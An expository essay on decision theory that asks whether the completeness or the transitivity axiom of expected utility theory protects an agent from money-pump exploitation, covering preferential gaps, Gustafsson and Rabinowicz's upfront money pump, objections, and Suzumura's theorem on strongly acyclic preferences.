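# Whether Completeness or Transitivity Protects an Agent from Exploitation

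## The question and the axioms behind it

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. In this theory, an agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes choices, assigns each possible outcome a number called a utility, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which patterns of preference fit this description. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms, and people have argued ever since about whether a rational agent must meet them. A popular argument for meeting them is that an agent that breaks them will agree to a series of trades that leaves it with less money and nothing in return.

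Users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, briefly discussed whether that argument covers all four axioms. In *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, a user called AK asked why anyone should accept completeness, the axiom under which an agent can compare every pair of options. AK had no idea how to compare a world whose only food is peach ice cream with a world in which Shakespeare never existed, and did not regard the two as equally good either. Another participant replied that an agent without a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function risks being "mugged by wandering Bayesians". A Bayesian is someone who reasons with probabilities and revises them by Bayes's rule. The participant imagined one called Dr Malicious, who steers people towards choices where their preferences are in disorder and then trades against them. AK was not convinced and suggested,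 without having done the math, that the vulnerability comes from failing transitivity, the axiom that makes preferences line up in a consistent order, rather than completeness.

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea violates transitivity, because their preferences run in a circle. Completeness fails when a preference is missing, as when someone cannot rank the ice cream against Shakespeare. If AK's conjecture is right, the threat of exploitation supports only part of expected utility theory, and an agent could leave some things unranked without becoming exploitable.

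### The four axioms and the theorem

The options in the theorem are lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible final outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A sure thing is a lottery with only one possible outcome. The notation pX + (1−p)Z stands for a compound lottery that yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise.

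The basic relation is weak preference. X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. Indifference, X ∼ Y, means that both hold. With these in hand the axioms are:

- **Completeness.** For all lotteries X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both).
- **Transitivity.** If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- **Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every lottery Z and every probability p above 0 and below 1.
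- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both above 0 and below 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

Independence means that if an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, doesn't change that preference. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

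The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a real number to each outcome, such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. Expected utility is a weighted sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, for an act A, as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

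where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The encyclopedia's example is a choice about an umbrella. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 6, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 6 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 × (1 − r), where r is the probability of rain, so the agent leaves it at home when r is below 0.4.

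It is easy to check the half of the theorem that says preferences represented by expected utility satisfy the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two real numbers can be compared, and "at least as great as" is transitive. Independence holds because the expected utility of pX + (1−p)Z is p · EU(X) + (1−p) · EU(Z). When this is compared with the same mixture of Y and Z, the Z terms cancel, and the difference has the same sign as EU(X) − EU(Y). Continuity holds because a value strictly between two others is less than a mixture weighted heavily enough towards the upper one, and greater than a mixture weighted heavily enough towards the lower. So an agent that fails to compare even one pair of lotteries has no utility function of this kind.

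The other half builds the function out of the preferences, and it shows what completeness contributes. In a finite set of outcomes, the best outcome, b, is given utility 1 and the worst, w, is given utility 0. The utility of any outcome o in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having o for sure and a lottery that yields b with probability p and w otherwise. But an agent might prefer the lottery whenever p is above 0.6, prefer o whenever p is below 0.4, and have no preference either way in the middle, with no single point of indifference. The method then gives a range rather than a single utility. Picking any number in that range would be arbitrary and would credit the agent with comparisons it does not make.

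Nothing in the axioms or the proof concerns trades, traders or losses. The theorem shows only that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms exactly when the agent maximises the expectation of some function. John Wentworth, in *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, a LessWrong post from no later than July 2018, answered the complaint that nobody has preferences over every possible state of the universe by writing that completeness is there "to keep the math clean". He claimed that the core ideas of the proof still show that an agent lacking a utility function over some neighbourhood of states can be exploited using those states alone. But the proof doesn't show this, because it doesn't involve exploitation at all. A commenter under the post objected that the theorem would hold even if violating an axiom never led to a loss, and that violations might lead to losses even if the theorem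 were false. The commenter then invited anyone to construct a Dutch book (a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens) against an agent whose only fault is incompleteness.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The claim that expected utility maximisers are safe from exploitation neither implies nor follows from the similar-sounding claim that all other agents are open to it. AK granted the first claim and doubted the second. This position is consistent, and it would be correct if some agents without a utility function were also safe.

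The claim of vulnerability is also the much broader of the two. By the theorem, an agent lacks a utility function whenever it violates at least one axiom. Showing that every such agent is exploitable therefore requires a separate argument for each axiom, since an argument about agents with cyclic preferences doesn't cover agents whose preferences have gaps but no cycles. Gustafsson accepts this and takes the axioms one at a time. He holds that there are compelling exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and almost such an argument for continuity. He and AK therefore disagree outright about completeness.

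AK's correspondent on LessWrong agreed that the intuition about transitivity is a good one, but maintained that an agent with missing preferences will still do something when it faces a choice, and that this behaviour is exploitable unless it implies an ordering. The correspondent named Wall Street and Las Vegas as places where people definitely lose money for violating the axioms. These examples are weak evidence about completeness. A gambler who loses at roulette may have misjudged the odds, or may enjoy the evening enough to pay for it, and neither involves being unable to rank two options.

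### A missing preference is not a tie

Much of the dispute depends on keeping "I have no preference between these" apart from "these are equally good". The definitions allow four combinations:

| Does X ≿ Y hold? | Does Y ≿ X hold? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (X ∼ Y) |
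| No | No | Preferential gap (X ∥ Y) |

Completeness forbids only the last row. The last two rows can look alike to an observer, since in both the agent lacks a strict preference and may pick either option. The observer can tell them apart by slightly improving one option and checking whether the agent now prefers it.

An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Most people are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Adding a bill to one pot makes them prefer it, and removing a bill makes them prefer the other, because any small change in value breaks indifference. Someone may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to either one. This is a preferential gap, because some small improvements leave the agent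 without a preference. A large improvement, such as adding a million dollars to the egg, might still create one.

Transitivity explains why the test works. The agent strictly prefers the egg with a dollar added (A+) to the egg alone (A). If it were also indifferent between the egg and the album (B), so that A ∼ B, transitivity would require it to prefer A+ to B, so that A+ ≻ B. An agent with transitive preferences that does not prefer A+ to B is therefore not indifferent between A and B.

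AK began this argument in reply to another commenter in the thread, who had proposed counting an agent as indifferent whenever it cannot decide in the time allowed. That proposal makes completeness true by definition. AK objected that treating "unable to decide" as "equally preferable" leads to a contradiction or a trivial case once transitivity is added, and offered to work it out. If the agent is undecided between A+ and B, and between B and A, and both count as indifference, then A+ ∼ B and B ∼ A, so by transitivity A+ ∼ A. This contradicts the agent's strict preference for the egg with the dollar (A+) over the egg without it (A).

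Relabelling gaps as ties therefore only moves the problem from completeness to transitivity. A commenter under Wentworth's post defined "at most as good as" as "not strictly better than", which leaves no room for gaps, and concluded that the threat of exploitation supports completeness and transitivity equally well. Later in the same comment, the commenter corrected this, noting that under that definition an agent with a gap appears as an agent whose indifference is not transitive. The commenter did not think anyone could exploit an agent for that. AK's conjecture depends on the same choice of words, since someone who counts gaps as indifference will say that AK's harmless agent violates transitivity, the axiom AK thought was dangerous to break. Even when gaps and ties are kept apart, transitivity is different from the ban on circles, because an agent can have X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z but a gap between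 X and Z. Economists use an intermediate condition called strong acyclicity, which forbids only those loops of weak preference that contain a strict one.

Whether real agents have gaps is disputed. A hard comparison sometimes turns out to have an answer. One reader of AK's question chose to give up Shakespeare, because he is one writer and the foods other than peach ice cream are nearly all the foods there are. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *Consequences of comparability* that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences, and so no gaps. But the commenter who asked for a Dutch book cited the game theorist Robert Aumann, whose 1962 paper "Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" described completeness as perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. The conjecture about exploitation doesn't depend on who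 is right, because it concerns what would happen to an agent with gaps, if there is one.

### Offers, trees and losses

A souring of an option A, written A−, is the same option made slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and unchanged in the others, such as the egg with a dollar less in the owner's pocket. The opposite, like A+ above, is a sweetening. Gustafsson assumes that if X ≻ Y, there is some souring X− such that X− ≻ Y. Anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so will give up some small amount to have X instead of Y. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every trap by refusing to pay for anything, including the things it prefers.

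A decision tree sets out a series of offers. Suppose an agent owns A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the trader then offers to swap B for C.

```
Node 1 --- refuse ---> A
   |
 accept
   |
Node 2 --- refuse ---> B
   |
 accept
   |
   C
```

Each node is a point at which the agent chooses, and the letters at the ends are what it finally holds. Suppose its preferences are C ≻ A ≻ B. An agent that considers each offer in isolation turns down the first swap, because B is worse than A, and never gets to the second. An agent that looks ahead using backward induction does better. It predicts its later choices first and uses those predictions to make its earlier ones. Since it would swap B for C at node 2, accepting at node 1 leads to C and refusing leaves it with A, so it accepts.

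Gustafsson's use of backward induction relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options the agent can still reach. At node 2, the agent therefore compares only B with C, even though it once owned A and could have kept it. Much of the later disagreement about missing preferences is about whether an agent has to obey this principle.

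If A− replaces C, an agent that starts with A and accepts both swaps ends with A minus a dollar. It has three available plans: keep A, take B and stop, or take B and then A−. The last is a dominated plan, meaning one that leaves the agent with something it strictly disprefers to what another available plan would have given. This holds whatever the agent thinks of B, because A ≻ A− is enough. When an agent follows such a plan through a series of offers it knew about in advance, the series is a money pump, and if a trader ends up with the dollar, the trader has exploited the agent. The loss doesn't require a trader. Wentworth fairly points out that an agent that stumbles into a bad series of trade-offs loses the same resources as one that an enemy leads there.

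Gustafsson requires that the exploiter use no knowledge of what will happen that the agent lacks, and that the agent know the whole set-up before its first choice. These conditions exclude losses that come from ignorance. Suppose a collector sells an egg for $1,000 to a dealer who knows that a museum will offer $5,000 for it tomorrow. The collector has missed out on $4,000, but a collector with flawless preferences and the same information would have made the same sale, so we can't infer from the loss whether the collector's preferences are coherent. If an agent that can see the entire decision tree and reason about it still ends up with A−, ignorance can't explain the loss, and we have reason to suspect its preferences.

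The tree also gives a small proof of the claim that AK granted, that a utility function brings safety. Let the utility of A be 10 and that of A− be 9. If B is worth more than 9, the agent would refuse the swap at node 2, so it ends with A or with B and never with A−. If B is worth 9 or less, the best it could get by going on to node 2 is worth 9, so it refuses at node 1 and keeps A. The same reasoning covers any finite tree in which every step is certain: working back from the end, the agent carries the highest available number towards the start, and no route to a lower one can tempt it. (Trees with chance events in them call on independence as well.)

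This proof assumes that B has a place on the scale, either above 9 or not. B has no such place for an owner of the egg who has a gap between the egg and the album that a dollar either way does not close. For this agent, A ∥ B and A− ∥ B both hold, so neither case of the proof applies. The proof therefore cannot guarantee that the agent will avoid A−, although the agent may still avoid it.

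## How a cycle of preferences is exploited

Unlike the owner of the egg and the album, who lacks a preference, an agent with cyclic preferences has a definite preference at every step, but those preferences form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example set in 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean has two other contracts, an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to them than $500, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But they prefer C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Their preferences are therefore A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

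The dean knows this and takes bribes. The candidate pays him $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate is now back with contract A and $60 poorer, and the dean is offering C again.

The story goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. In their version, the candidate is a Mr. S., the bribe is $25, and he trades in the order C, B, A. Before introducing the bribes, they give a different argument against his preferences. They write that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no alternative, and that Mr. S. cannot make one because whichever job he takes, he would rather have another.

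They also had an axiom requiring that every two alternatives be comparable. In their paper, where the pump first appeared, they used it only against cycles, not against missing preferences. They conceded that the comparability axiom might seem excessive, and wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They therefore applied the theory only to sets of alternatives that the person can compare.

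People can form cyclic preferences for fairly sensible reasons. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so prefers less sugar in those cases. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* gives a more extreme case, with a hundred options compared in a hundred respects. Each option can be better than the one before it in ninety-nine respects, while the first is still better than the last in ninety-nine. Anyone who prefers whichever option is better in most respects then has a cycle a hundred steps long.

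### The standard pump and the way out of it

The dean's story includes more bribes than are needed to exploit the agent. In the standard money pump, the first two exchanges are free and the agent pays only for the third, so it ends with A−, which here is the full professorship less $20. The agent still prefers A− to B, since $20 is less than the margin by which it prefers A to B. It also prefers C to A−, just as it prefers C to A.

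```
Node 1 --- refuse ---> A
   |
 accept
   |
Node 2 --- refuse ---> C
   |
 accept
   |
Node 3 --- refuse ---> B
   |
 accept
   |
   A−
```

An agent that treats each offer as the only one it will get accepts all three and ends with A−. Decision theorists call this myopic choice.

The agent can be exploited even if it surveys the whole tree beforehand. It might list everything it could end up with (A, A−, B and C) and choose an acceptable option to aim for. It can't look for an option to which it prefers no other, because a cycle contains no such option. Gustafsson therefore uses a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some other option both to that option and to everything to which that option is preferred. Because A is available, the rule excludes A−, but it doesn't exclude A, B or C. The agent may then reasonably aim for B and make the first two exchanges.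 At node 3, however, A is no longer available, so the rule no longer excludes A−, and the agent pays.

The agent avoids exploitation by predicting its own later choices. At node 3 it would take A− over B, so accepting at node 2 would lead to A−. Since the agent prefers C to A−, it would refuse at node 2 and keep C. Accepting at node 1 therefore leads to C, which the agent prefers to A, so it makes that one exchange and stops. The candidate becomes an assistant professor with a salary of $6,000 and pays the dean nothing.

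The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a version in which every exchange costs a penny. An agent with foresight pays for the first exchange and refuses the second. This is an ordinary purchase rather than exploitation, because the agent prefers what it now has, even at the price of a penny, to what it had before.

Rabinowicz shows that the agent still escapes when the cycle has more than three steps or the offers continue for extra rounds, as long as any refusal ends the series. The agent can keep what it owns by refusing the first offer. It correctly foresees where trading will lead, so it trades only if it prefers that result to what it owns. Rabinowicz had already argued in 1995 that foresight defeats the pump.

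### A trader who keeps coming back

In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that foresight doesn't stop. The trader has three chances to make an offer, and if the agent refuses, the trader makes the same offer again at the next chance. What the agent ends up with depends only on how many offers it accepts:

| Offers accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A− |

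The agent prefers each row to the row above it, so at the last stage it accepts whatever the trader offers. At the second stage it knows this, so accepting there leads to one more trade in total than refusing. The extra trade gives it B instead of C if it refused the first offer, and A− instead of B if it accepted, so it accepts in either case. At the first stage, accepting therefore leads to three trades and A−, while refusing leads to two trades and B. The agent prefers A−, so it accepts and goes on to pay for A.

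The difficulty is that the agent must expect to choose rationally later on. Suppose it expects instead that, after accepting the first offer, it would irrationally refuse the other two and be left with C. Refusing the first offer would bring it B, which it prefers to C, so it refuses and avoids exploitation. A rational agent can have this expectation, because it would make the later mistakes only after accepting the first offer, which would already be a mistake. To rule the expectation out, we have to assume that a rational agent still trusts itself to choose rationally even after it has just acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, consider this assumption too demanding.

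### The Upfront Money Pump

Their own design reverses the standard pump. The trader offers A−, B and C in that order, always in exchange for A, and the series ends when the agent accepts an offer rather than when the agent refuses one.

```
Node 1 --- accept ---> A−
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 2 --- accept ---> B
   |
 refuse
   |
Node 3 --- accept ---> C
   |
 refuse
   |
   A
```

In the dean's office, the candidate holds contract A, and the dean first offers to end the meeting if the candidate pays $20. If the candidate refuses, he offers the associate professorship for free, and if they refuse that too, he offers the assistant professorship.

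At node 3 the agent chooses between A and C. It prefers C, so it would accept the trade. Refusing at node 2 therefore leads to C, while accepting leads to B. The agent prefers B, so it would accept there too. Refusing at node 1 therefore leads to B, while accepting leads to A−. The agent prefers A−, so it accepts and pays $20 to keep the contract it already had.

Rabinowicz's earlier result doesn't protect the agent here, because one refusal no longer secures what it owns. To keep A, the agent has to refuse three times, and it pays because it foresees that it won't. A myopic agent would turn down A− and then B because it prefers A to both, then take C and leave without losing any money. A trader who wants to profit from a cycle therefore has to know how the agent makes decisions as well as what it prefers.

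Gustafsson and Rabinowicz compare their tree with one that Rabinowicz published in 2001. In that tree the agent holds A and can reach A+, which is A with some extra money, by accepting offers of B, C and A+ in turn. Any refusal ends the series. If the agent prefers C to A+, it would keep C at the last node, B at the one before and A at the first. It passes up the extra money, but nobody has taken anything from it, so this tree doesn't show exploitation.

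### How much self-trust the pump needs

In the upfront pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use this to replace the strong assumption about self-trust with a much weaker one. They assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at nodes it can reach without having chosen irrationally, and they argue by contradiction from there.

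Refusing at node 1 is irrational, as assuming the opposite shows. If refusing there isn't irrational, the agent reaches node 2 still rational and still trusting itself. If refusing at node 2 isn't irrational either, the agent would also be rational at node 3 and take C, and it would know this at node 2. But then refusing at node 2 would be irrational, because the agent could have B, which it prefers to C. So it would take B at node 2. The agent knows this at node 1, so refusing there means giving up A− for B, although it prefers A−. That is irrational, which contradicts the first assumption.

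Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that we can consistently suppose accepting to be rational, so we need not conclude that the agent goes wrong whatever it does. An agent that expects to end up with B if it refuses has a good reason to take A−.

The design extends to a cycle of any length. If A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … ≻ Aₙ ≻ A₁ and the agent holds A₁, the trader first offers A₁−, then A₂, A₃ and so on up to Aₙ. The agent would take Aₙ at the last node, Aₙ₋₁ at the node before it, and so on back to the first node, where it takes A₁− and so pays. The definition of strict preference already rules out cycles with fewer than three steps, so they need no pump.

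The loss can also be as large as the trader likes. The trader repeats the cycle of offers many times and prices each offer one cent above the one that follows it. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, and the one before that is A for three. Reasoning backwards from the last offer, the agent would accept at every node, because for one extra cent it gets something it prefers to what it would get by declining. The first offer in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's tree is A for $1,000,000.02, and the agent takes it.

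This tree has more than a hundred million nodes, and the agent has to keep its cycle of preferences however much the options cost. A candidate on $5,000 a year would presumably stop caring about rank well before the price reached $1 million. But Frederic Schick, who thought that foresight stops the pump, pointed out that the argument works if the agent pays any amount for something it could have kept.

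Some pumps avoid backward induction altogether. In Tom Dougherty's, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It exchanges a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B and a small fee for one of A. The agent prefers to make each exchange whatever it does about the other two, and after all three it has its original bundle and less money. This works for goods that come in units, provided the agent values an extra unit the same however many it has, so it doesn't work for professorships. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that Dougherty has to assume that accepting one trade doesn't affect how rationally the agent handles the next.

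### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists six premises in the argument that rational preferences contain no cycles:

- The agent uses backward induction, at least at nodes it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- A rational agent that knows the whole set-up does not pay for something it could have kept by walking away from every offer. He calls this the Principle of Unexploitability.
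- An agent that prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so there is a souring X− with X ≻ X− ≻ Y.
- Decision-tree separability holds, so only options the agent can still reach bear on what it is rational to choose.
- The series of offers in the upfront pump is possible.
- If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, then they are irrational in every situation. He calls this the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability.

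Completeness isn't one of the listed premises, and the tree doesn't require it either. The agent compares C with A at node 3, B with C at node 2, and A− with B at node 1. The first two preferences belong to the cycle, and the third comes from the premise about margins.

To check this, suppose the agent has a preferential gap between C and A−. In the standard pump, the agent has to compare C and A− at node 2, so backward induction no longer determines what it will do. In the upfront pump, it never has to compare them, so it pays just as before. It would still pay if it also had gaps between other things, such as eggs and albums.

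Unlike the case against cycles, Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness, and his argument for independence relies on both completeness and transitivity. Someone who rejects completeness can therefore still accept the whole case against cycles. This supports the half of AK's conjecture that says cycles are dangerous, but it doesn't bear on the half that says gaps are harmless.

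### Seeing the pattern and refusing

Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees what the trader is doing can stop trading. He wrote, in a line that Rabinowicz quotes, that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". He was right about the standard pump, but in the upfront pump the agent foresees that refusing the first offer will leave it with B.

The agent could plan to refuse all three offers. To follow that plan, it would have to turn down C at node 3 even though it would prefer C to A at that point. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming decision-tree separability, and his case for that assumption appears with his argument about incomplete preferences.

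In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong user doubts the same assumptions but doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are fine. Strictly speaking, the agent in these trees can remember everything, but under separability a past offer gives it no reason to choose differently now. In the upfront pump, the agent pays at the first node, so it has no earlier offers to remember.

Others have objected that the agent does nothing wrong at node 1. It can't make its later self refuse B and C, so A is not really among its options, and A− is the best it can get. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is reasonable given the preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. The agent can't rely on its later self to keep A because that later self has the same cyclic preferences.

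In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a more careful way of refusing, which he called self-regulation. Where it can, the agent avoids any option that might lead, through rationally permitted choices, to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. It would not have picked A− from that list, because the presence of A rules it out. So it refuses at node 1, takes B at node 2, and loses nothing.

Gustafsson first answers that the proof by contradiction still shows that refusing at node 1 is irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent avoids exploitation even so. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because he is asking what rationality requires. But it is highly relevant to whether cycles lead to losses, and Ahmed is right that the agent avoids exploitation in this tree. Gustafsson's second answer, a pump designed for self-regulating agents, is therefore more important here.

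Suppose the agent owns a lottery ticket, G, that yields one of the three contracts, each with a probability of one third. G− is the same ticket with $20 taken off every prize. A third ticket, H, has the prizes moved round and $40 taken off each:

| Ticket | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
| G− | A less $20 | B less $20 | C less $20 |
| H | C less $40 | A less $40 | B less $40 |

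The trader first offers to exchange G for G−. If the agent refuses, the draw takes place, and the trader then offers to exchange the contract drawn for the one below it in the row for H. If $40 is too small to disturb the cycle, the agent accepts in all three cases, because it prefers C to A, A to B and B to C. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing H. But H gives the same chances of the same three contracts as G− and costs $20 more, so the agent takes G−, paying $20 for chances it already had. Self-regulation doesn't help, because the agent must end up with either G− or H, and both are worse than G.

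This pump also assumes that the agent prefers the cheaper of two tickets with the same chances. That assumption is hard to deny in general, but an agent with cyclic preferences has a reason to reject it. If the agent compares the tickets one event at a time, it prefers H to G in every event, even though H offers the same chances as G and $40 less. Its preferences therefore conflict with one of these two natural ways of comparing tickets even before a trader makes an offer.

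### Describing the outcomes more finely

A candidate might insist that paying the $20 would leave them with A−-when-they-could-have-kept-A, which they like less than B. They would then refuse at node 1 and take the associate professorship, even though they still prefer plain A− (the full professorship less $20) to B.

Davidson and colleagues defended transitivity by describing alternatives more finely. They suggested that if someone values X above Y and Y above Z at one time, and Z above X later, we should treat X at the earlier time and X at the later time as different alternatives, so that the apparent cycle disappears. But we can remove any cycle this way. As Gustafsson points out, if there is no limit on how finely we may describe outcomes, no series of choices could count against anyone's preferences.

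Gustafsson's limit is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when a rational agent must be indifferent between them. The coffee example seems to conflict with this limit. If a drinker must be indifferent between cups they can't tell apart, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. One lump should then be the same outcome as three, but the drinker can taste the difference. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three lumps, since three tastes different from one but not from two.

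Applied to the pump, the limit works only if a rational agent can't care about the bare fact that it could have kept A. Gustafsson argues for this separately, and his claim is quite plausible when that fact has no effect on the agent's life. But if a candidate will feel humiliated for years about having bribed the dean, the humiliation is part of the outcome. If it is bad enough to make the candidate prefer B, the dean isn't offering a slight souring of A, and he needs another way to charge the $20.

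### Trades that cannot happen, or never do

John Broome described a case in which the trader can't make the offers. Someone would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. They would also rather go mountaineering than stay at home, since staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences don't form a cycle, because staying at home when the alternative is Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Suppose this person also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. That completes a cycle, but nobody could ever face a choice between those two outcomes, because if mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the only alternative.

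Gustafsson replies that this person may rationally care about being a coward, but not about which alternatives are on offer. The outcome in the tree should therefore be staying at home without being a coward, and he thinks someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering. His reply relies on the same limit on descriptions as the previous reply, so anyone who rejects the limit can reject both.

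Population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different people in them, provides a harder case. In world A, a large population is very happy. World B contains those people and a great many others, all with lives barely worth living. In world C, the original people are very happy and the others are slightly worse off than in B, though their lives are still worth living. Many people prefer A to B and B to C. They also prefer C to A, because C only adds lives worth living, so their preferences form a cycle. The pump would be impossible if people could only have come into existence through the exact chain of causes that produced them, because no series of choices could then lead to the same extra people by different routes. Gustafsson rejects that view of identity. He argues that nobody thinks a given person could have died in only one way, and that we should treat the beginnings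 of lives in the same way as their ends.

An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited by a trader who knows its preferences and how it makes decisions, and who can make binding offers in the right order. Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may reasonably think it unlikely that it will ever meet such a trader. Gustafsson replies with the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, which holds that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet. He is explicit that his argument doesn't aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones tend to have bad effects. How often an agent with cyclic preferences will lose money depends on its environment.

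Rabinowicz grants that such a trader could succeed but doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. He compares the agent to a married couple who share property. The wife ranks Y first, X second and Z last, while her husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can exchange X for Y with the wife, Y for Z with the husband, and Z for X with the wife again, charging a fee each time. The couple loses money, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or makes a foolish trade. Rabinowicz thinks that a single person's choices at different times may be like the couple's, and that good coordination over time is desirable but not rationally required.

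Gustafsson discusses a similar comparison, between one person at different times and two players who both end up worse off by pursuing their own interests. He says the players fail because they want different things, whereas the agent in a money pump wants the same things throughout and knows what it has already done. That difference is real and applies to the couple as well, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. Rabinowicz also holds that a cycle may be well founded when options differ in many respects, and that a bad consequence can't by itself cancel good grounds. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz present the pump and leave open whether falling for it is irrational.

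## What completeness adds to the ban on cycles

The pump that exploits the dean's candidate works only on an agent whose strict preferences form a cycle. Transitivity is a stronger condition than having no such cycle, since an agent with X ≿ Y ≿ Z and a gap between X and Z violates transitivity without having a cycle. People often summarise the lesson by saying that transitive preferences protect an agent from exploitation, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro treats the ban on cycles as if it were transitivity.

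Strong acyclicity bans loops of weak preference with at least one strict step. It is weaker than transitivity but stronger than the ban on cycles of strict preference. Every transitive agent satisfies it, because if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then transitivity gives X₁ ≿ Xₙ, which rules out Xₙ ≻ X₁.

The converse, that strong acyclicity implies transitivity, needs completeness. Suppose that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, but not X ≿ Z. Completeness then requires Z ≿ X, and since X ≿ Z fails, Z ≻ X. X, Y and Z therefore form a cycle with one strict preference, which strong acyclicity forbids. So for an agent with complete preferences, strong acyclicity and transitivity are the same condition. Without completeness, Z ≿ X may fail as well, in which case the agent has a gap between X and Z, and the three options don't form a cycle.

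In the complete case, Z ≻ X is strict, but each of the other two steps can be strict or a tie. Ignoring how the options are lettered, there are three possible patterns: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A and A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. Only the first is a cycle of strict preferences. The third is quite natural. For example, the coffee drinker in *Money-Pump Arguments* can tell one lump of sugar from three but neither from two. If they care only about taste, and A is three lumps, B is one and C is two, their preferences are A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A.

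A loop with a single tie can also come from the way people price gambles. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, consider an agent whose preferences are acyclic and satisfy all the axioms of expected utility except transitivity. They remark that such an agent would not fall for a "strict money pump scheme", but show that it may strictly prefer lottery P to lottery Q and still be willing to sell P for less than it would demand for Q. Suppose its minimum selling price is $40 for P and $60 for Q. Then P ≻ Q, Q ≻ $50, $50 ≻ $40 and $40 ∼ P. A trader could buy P for $40, sell the agent Q for $50, and exchange P for Q. The agent would then have P again and be $10 poorer, provided that it doesn't look ahead and will pay $50 for Q, which it wouldn't sell at that price. So a ban on strict cycles isn't enough to prevent exploitation, even when preferences are complete.

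### Suzumura's theorem

In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that an agent's missing preferences can be filled in without contradicting the preferences it has if and only if those preferences are strongly acyclic. The result of filling them in is called an ordering extension, which is a complete and transitive ordering that keeps all the original weak and strict preferences. In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) present the theorem as a strengthening of Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 result that every transitive relation has an ordering extension.

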